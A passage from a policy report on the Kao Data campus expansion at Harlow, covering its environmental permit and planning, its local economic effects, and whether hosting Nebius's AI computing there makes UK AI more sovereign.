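At KLON-02 and KLON-03, spilled fuel would flow into separators that can hold about a tanker's worth. KLON-01, the older building, has no separator, so fuel could enter the public drain that carries rainwater away from the site. The Agency identified the problem during an inspection in November 2025, about seven years after the building opened. The expansion makes this existing problem slightly worse by adding two generators at KLON-01, each with its own tank.

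Kao Data also chose not to fully survey existing contamination before the expansion. The Agency accepted this because the site's earlier uses were unlikely to have left much pollution. But if anyone finds contaminated soil when the campus closes, Kao Data may struggle to prove it wasn't responsible.

### Improvements the Agency required

The Environment Agency gave Kao Data four tasks when it issued the permit:

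| Task | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Plan how to measure the exhaust gases | 3 September 2026 |
| Show that the exhaust treatment works as promised | 3 September 2026 |
| Write an air quality plan for long power cuts, together with the council | 3 December 2026 |
| Map the site's drains and propose a fix wherever water can bypass an oil separator | 3 December 2026 |

All four dates have passed, though the Agency can agree to later ones. It may well have done so for the exhaust treatment, since Kao Data didn't expect to commission KLON-03's generators until the fourth quarter. The air quality plan, which matters most to neighbours, has to set out how Kao Data would try to keep a power cut below 50 hours and how its response would vary with the weather and the time of day.

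### How the campus gets planning permission

The campus is in an area where Harlow Council has used Local Development Orders. These orders grant planning permission in advance for certain types of development, as Havering Council's *Havering Local Planning Authority opens consultation on proposed LDO* (2026) explains for a different data centre project. A developer whose plans fit the order doesn't need to make a full planning application, but usually has to send the council details to check.

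Harlow Council's *London Road North Local Development Order* refers to a separate London Road South order, which probably covers Kao Data. HDR mentions a planning application in connection with the noise study, so parts of the expansion may have needed their own approval.

Local Development Orders make building faster and more predictable, which helps a company trying to sign a tenant. But they disadvantage residents, whose main chance to comment comes while the council is drafting the order. At Harlow, that was long before anyone knew that Nebius would fill KLON-03 with AI computers.

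The permit consultation didn't make up for this. It ran from 21 July to 18 August 2025, and anyone could respond. But the consultation page, the Environment Agency's *CM17 9NA, HARLOW OPERATIONS LIMITED, EPR/WE4588AB/V002* (2025), said the Agency couldn't consider the site's location or whether to allow the activity in principle. The Agency also excluded comments about noise from traffic outside the site. Its decision lists only UKHSA's response, which is weak evidence of local support because people with broader objections had little reason to write in.

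### Further building on the campus

Kao Data plans to build another data centre on the campus after KLON-03. *Kao Data Announces Major Expansion of Harlow Campus* (Driver, 2025) reported that the company would add two data centres alongside KLON-01 and KLON-02, and KLON-03 appears to be one of them. The next would be KLON-07, with four data halls and about 261,000 square feet (24,000 square metres) of space, according to Data Center Map's *Kao Data KLON-07*. That is more than the area of three football pitches, spread over several floors.

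The current permit covers only the first three buildings. If KLON-07 needed 11 generators, as KLON-03 does, the campus would have 36. Kao Data would have to model the air quality again, and the modelled result for emergency running is already close to the limit. The company could lower that result by fitting exhaust treatment to the ten engines that lack it, starting with KLON-01's.

Sweco calculated that a fourth data centre would shield the nearest home from the noise of full-load tests at KLON-02. The calculation didn't include the noise that the new building's own chillers and generators would add.

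### Jobs, local revenue and the grid

KLON-03 will probably create few permanent jobs for its size. A data centre like this typically needs a few dozen people, mainly shift engineers, security guards and technicians who replace faulty servers. Construction employs many more, but only for a year or two, and specialist contractors often bring workers from elsewhere.

Offices employ far more people than data centres in the same amount of space. The original plans for the campus included 215,000 square feet of office space, according to Data Centre Solutions' *KAO Data Campus combines high quality offices*. At about 12 square metres a person, that would hold around 1,700 workers.

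Business rates, the tax on commercial property, could be a more lasting benefit. Government valuers base the tax on the property's estimated annual rent, leaving out much of the specialist equipment. At an assumed rent of £5 million a year, KLON-03's bill would be about £2.5 million. Data Centre Solutions described the campus as the first part of the Harlow Enterprise Zone to go ahead. Local authorities in these zones can generally keep the growth in business rates for 25 years instead of sharing it with central government, so Harlow and its neighbours may benefit more than usual. They would gain less if the zone gave the business a discount.

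The expansion shouldn't make power cuts more likely for local homes, because the campus has its own substation and high-voltage feeds. But the capacity Kao Data has reserved isn't available to anyone else. If the network around Harlow ran short of capacity, a new factory or housing estate might have to wait for an upgrade or help pay for one.

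## Does the deployment make UK AI more sovereign?

The deployment makes UK AI slightly more sovereign. It puts more AI computing in the UK, under the authority of British courts and regulators. Much of it will run open models, which their makers can't withdraw once Nebius has a copy. But Nebius, a Dutch company, owns the computers and decides who uses them, and the chips are American.

Kao Data ended its June release by promising computing power that "underpins the UK Government's sovereign AI ambitions". It was describing all its planned sites, including those in London and Greater Manchester. Nebius made a narrower claim in its own announcement. It promised "domestic compute capacity" and used the word "sovereign" only in the name of a government fund.

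### What "sovereign" can mean

People use the term for at least five different things, and Harlow does much better on some than on others:

| Meaning | Does Harlow qualify? |
|---|---|
| Data stays in the country | Yes, if the customer's contract keeps its work in the UK |
| UK law applies | Yes, but some foreign laws can apply too |
| British companies own it | Mostly not. Infratil of New Zealand owns just over half of Kao Data, and Nebius owns the computers |
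| The UK decides who gets capacity in a shortage | No. Nebius decides, within the limits of its contracts |
| The UK can build the chips and models | No. Nvidia designs the chips in the US, and the best-known open models are Chinese or American |

American shareholders don't necessarily control Nebius, although it trades in New York. Nebius' *Form 20-F* (2025), its annual report to the US financial regulator, lists about 200 million Class A shares and 35.7 million Class B shares at the end of 2024. Each Class B share carries ten votes, so Class B shareholders had about 64 per cent of the votes. Many of the Class B shares belong to a trust for the family of Arkady Volozh, the chief executive. Nebius has issued more Class A shares since then, which will have reduced the Class B shareholders' percentage of the votes.

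### How the government uses the word

Ministers have used "sovereign" both for having secure access to AI and for owning the companies that make it. When MPs asked for a definition, Kendall (2025), then the technology secretary, replied in December 2025 that sovereign capability meant the UK having "what it needs to become a global leader in AI", including domestic infrastructure and British companies able to compete. Under that definition, Harlow counts as domestic infrastructure regardless of who owns it.

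In February 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told a parliamentary committee that sovereignty meant having enough "strategic leverage" to guarantee access to critical inputs, according to a July briefing by the House of Lords Library. He described three ways to get this leverage: hold enough of those inputs, particularly chips; buy from a range of suppliers; and "build British".

The Harlow deployment improves the UK's access to chips by bringing thousands of them into the country. It also gives British customers another cloud supplier, which is useful because Amazon and Microsoft have almost 80 per cent of the market, according to Computer Weekly's *Science, Innovation and Technology committee chair questions UK’s tech sovereignty approach*. But the deployment increases the country's reliance on Nvidia and does nothing directly to build British chips or models.

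By November the government was placing more emphasis on British ownership. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) announced public investment in Fractile, a chip designer based in London and Bristol, and said that backing British companies would "reduce reliance on overseas technology". Fractile's other investors include CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company, so the government evidently accepts foreign investment in a sovereign AI company as long as the company itself is British.

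On 8 June, the day Nebius announced its investment, then prime minister Keir Starmer presented a plan to support British start-ups, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). The two announcements were easy to confuse. ITPro, for example, covered the Nebius deal under a headline about Nvidia's contribution to "UK sovereign AI plans".

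MPs have pressed for a clearer definition. Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty* reports that the government had declined to list the capabilities it considers sovereign, on national security grounds. The Commons science committee replied that withholding the list was unlikely to hide anything from Russia or China but left British companies "in the dark". Harlow wouldn't meet the law firm's own, much stricter definition, which requires one jurisdiction to contain, operate and govern the whole system.

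### Which foreign laws could reach Harlow?

US export controls cover advanced American chips wherever they are, so Nebius has to follow them if it wants to move or resell its GPUs at Harlow. The controls evidently don't prevent Nvidia from supplying the UK now, but the US government could change them. In its 2024 annual report, Nebius listed changing export controls and its dependence on a small number of hardware suppliers among its business risks.

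On 12 June, four days after the Nebius announcement, the US used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It lifted the restrictions on 1 July. The Commons science committee said the episode exposed "shortcomings" in a British approach that relies partly on alliances.

It's less clear whether the US could demand data from Nebius. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. The House of Lords Library describes the Act as applying to US-based companies, but a foreign company can also come under US jurisdiction if it does enough business there. Nebius probably does, because it announced its first American GPU cluster, in Kansas City, in 2024 and has since been developing much larger sites. No court appears to have ruled on whether the Act covers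 Nebius, and the answer could depend on which company in the group controls the data.

To get data from a provider under the Act, American officials need a legal order for that particular data, normally as part of a criminal investigation. An agreement between Britain and the US under the Act bars each side from using the agreement to target people in the other's territory, though US investigators may have other legal routes.

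EU law could apply as well. Since August 2026, authorities in EU countries have been able to order online service providers to hand over evidence in criminal cases, wherever the data is stored. The rules cover companies that offer services in the EU, as Nebius does, but they may not apply to a service it sells only to a British customer.

The British government's answers on this have been thin. In March 2026 a minister said the technology department hadn't made a central assessment of what the CLOUD Act meant for government data. In April Narayan told Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, that companies operating in the UK are subject to UK law. That is true, but they can also be subject to another country's law. In France in 2025, a Microsoft executive said under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent.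 Microsoft is an American company, so its position under US law is clearer than Nebius's.

### A hospital running an open model

Suppose a London hospital uses an open model at Harlow to summarise clinic letters. Keeping the work in the UK makes it easier to comply with data protection law, because the hospital doesn't need the extra safeguards required for sending personal data abroad. But Nebius has data centres in several countries, so the contract must require the letters to stay in the UK. It should also cover remote access by support staff overseas, which can count as sending data abroad. The hospital still has to keep the letters secure and have a lawful reason to process them.

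Macfarlanes also lists faster responses among the benefits of local computing. For this hospital the gain would be tiny. Light takes about 60 milliseconds to travel the roughly 12,000 kilometres from London to Virginia and back through optical fibre. Writing a 200-token summary at 80 milliseconds per token takes 16 seconds, so a doctor wouldn't notice the delay. An AI agent that made 100 requests one after another would finish about six seconds sooner with local computing.

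The open model gives the hospital more protection than the short distance does. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, its customers had no copy of the model to run elsewhere. If the maker of an open model stopped offering it, Nebius could keep running its copy. The hospital could also move the same model to another provider or to its own machines.

Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister and Meta executive, makes a similar argument for Chinese models in City AM's *UK is of ‘marginal relevance’*. He says British users could customise them and run them "in a sovereign way". He is right about access, but the hospital would still depend on foreign developers for better versions and have to check how the model behaves. The industry group techUK argues that independent testing matters more for control than where a system is hosted. Open models make testing easier because specialists can examine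 the exact version the hospital uses, and the hospital can then keep that version.

Local hosting wouldn't protect the hospital from everything:

- **A halt in chip exports.** Nebius's existing GPUs would continue to work, but spare parts could run short. The real problem would come around 2032, when Nebius is likely to want replacements.
- **A foreign order for patient data.** British hosting wouldn't necessarily block it. The best protection is to store as little as possible, since the model needs each letter for only a few seconds. Recent Nvidia GPUs can also keep data encrypted outside the chip, which makes it much harder for the operator to read.
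- **A change in Nebius's priorities.** Reserving dedicated GPUs would protect the hospital from slower responses and higher prices, but only until the contract ended.

The last of these matters most in a shortage, because Nebius has much larger customers than any hospital, including Microsoft and Meta. The government hasn't announced any right to priority access at Harlow. Ministers can requisition property in a serious emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which they couldn't do with a data centre in Virginia. But a shortage of GPUs alone almost certainly wouldn't qualify, and the machines would be hard to run without Nebius's software and staff.

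Guaranteeing AI capacity for hospitals might not cost much. If 200 NHS trusts, roughly the number in England, each summarised 2,000 letters a day, they would generate an average of about 900 tokens a second. One 72-GPU rack running DeepSeek R1 at half its benchmark speed could generate more than 250 times that. Reading the letters would take extra computing power, and AI agents would need far more, but a few of Harlow's roughly 140 GPU racks could support a lot of hospital work. The government could reserve them with an ordinary contract, without owning the building or the chips.

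### Adopting AI and creating it

Spencer Lamb, Kao Data's chief executive, has described the deal more cautiously than his company's press release did. He told Data Centre Magazine (2026) that the government's AI plan aimed to attract large-scale training and make the UK "an AI maker rather than an AI taker". Harlow is mainly for inference, so he called it "an important step on that longer journey rather than the whole of it". He also said a 22 MW inference deployment was "different in kind" from the 500 MW training zones in the plan.

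Lamb told Data Centre Magazine that much of the demand he sees is "AI adoption rather than AI creation", and that this affects how much long-term value the UK keeps. A hospital that summarises letters with a Chinese model is adopting AI, while a British company that trains a new model is creating it and can earn money by selling access to customers around the world.

The earlier cost estimates for Harlow give a rough idea of who gets the money. If GPU time sells for £3 an hour and the hardware lasts five years, every £100 that customers spend divides up like this:

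| Cost | Share of £100 | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | £58 | Mostly Nvidia and other foreign suppliers |
| Rent | £16 | Kao Data |
| Electricity | £15 | Energy suppliers and network companies |
| Everything else, including any profit | £10 | Nebius, its staff and its lenders |

So only about a third of the spending goes to the building and its electricity, and some of Kao Data's profit will go to New Zealand. But this leaves out what customers gain. If the summaries save doctors an hour a day, that benefit stays in Britain and could easily be worth more than the hospital pays for the computing.

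Lamb took a harder line before the deal. Lamb (2025) promoted a Kao Data paper, "AI Taker, not Maker", and Lamb (2026) wrote in March that the UK could either produce AI or become a country that "simply buys the AI from others". He wanted cheaper energy, more grid investment and rules that encourage model training, all of which would also help Kao Data. By August he had an inference customer, and his tone had softened. His assessment is still fairly credible, because he had little to gain by playing down his company's largest announcement of the year.

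His distinction is about how people use the machines, so Harlow would support AI creation too if Nebius rented GPUs there to British model developers such as Prima Mente. For now, the clearest British example is the start-up Cosine, which is using Isambard-AI rather than Harlow for its coding system. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* reports that BT, Lloyds and NatWest are among the institutions helping to shape Cosine's model, which was due in late 2026. Isambard-AI also uses Nvidia chips, so even this project depends on American hardware.

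### Is foreign-owned capacity a sensible first step?

Supporters of foreign investment base their case on what the UK can afford. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that the country can't outbuild the US or China and shouldn't try. It recommends aiming for enough "sovereign onshore capacity for critical inference" and committing any surplus to users such as British start-ups and universities. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, also rejects self-sufficiency, pointing out that the US and China control more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity. It advises countries to negotiate reliable access and concentrate on using AI widely.

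Harlow fits part of this advice. It is onshore and mainly for inference, and private companies are paying for it. But Nebius has made no public commitment to critical services or to universities. The Chatham House argument therefore supports sites like Harlow only if they meet conditions that nobody appears to have attached to this one.

Critics worry that the UK will come to depend on renting from foreign companies. The Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge (2025) found that the UK's partnerships with large technology companies gave it access to their products but didn't build domestic capacity. It recommended checking whether public spending on AI "builds UK capabilities or reinforces dependencies". MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Rewiring the state* (2026) that without a clear strategy the UK would be "at the mercy of foreign commercial and state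 actors".

These criticisms are mainly about public services and public money, so they apply less to a private deal like this one. Harlow also creates less lock-in than many cloud services, because customers can take an open model to another provider. But the critics are right that more foreign-owned data centres won't by themselves produce British chip designers or model developers. Someone has to fund them separately, as the government is doing with Fractile.

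The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In October 2025 the Bennett School of Public Policy described a hybrid approach, in which Britain controls the data layer and domestic start-ups build on it alongside foreign companies. *Sovereignty by design* (Feeney, 2026), a report for the think tank Re:State, proposes setting security and privacy requirements according to how sensitive a system is. Under that approach, a retailer's chatbot could run at Harlow with few restrictions. A hospital might need guaranteed capacity, a tested model and a second provider ready to take over, while a defence system might need British operators and a building that Nebius doesn't control.
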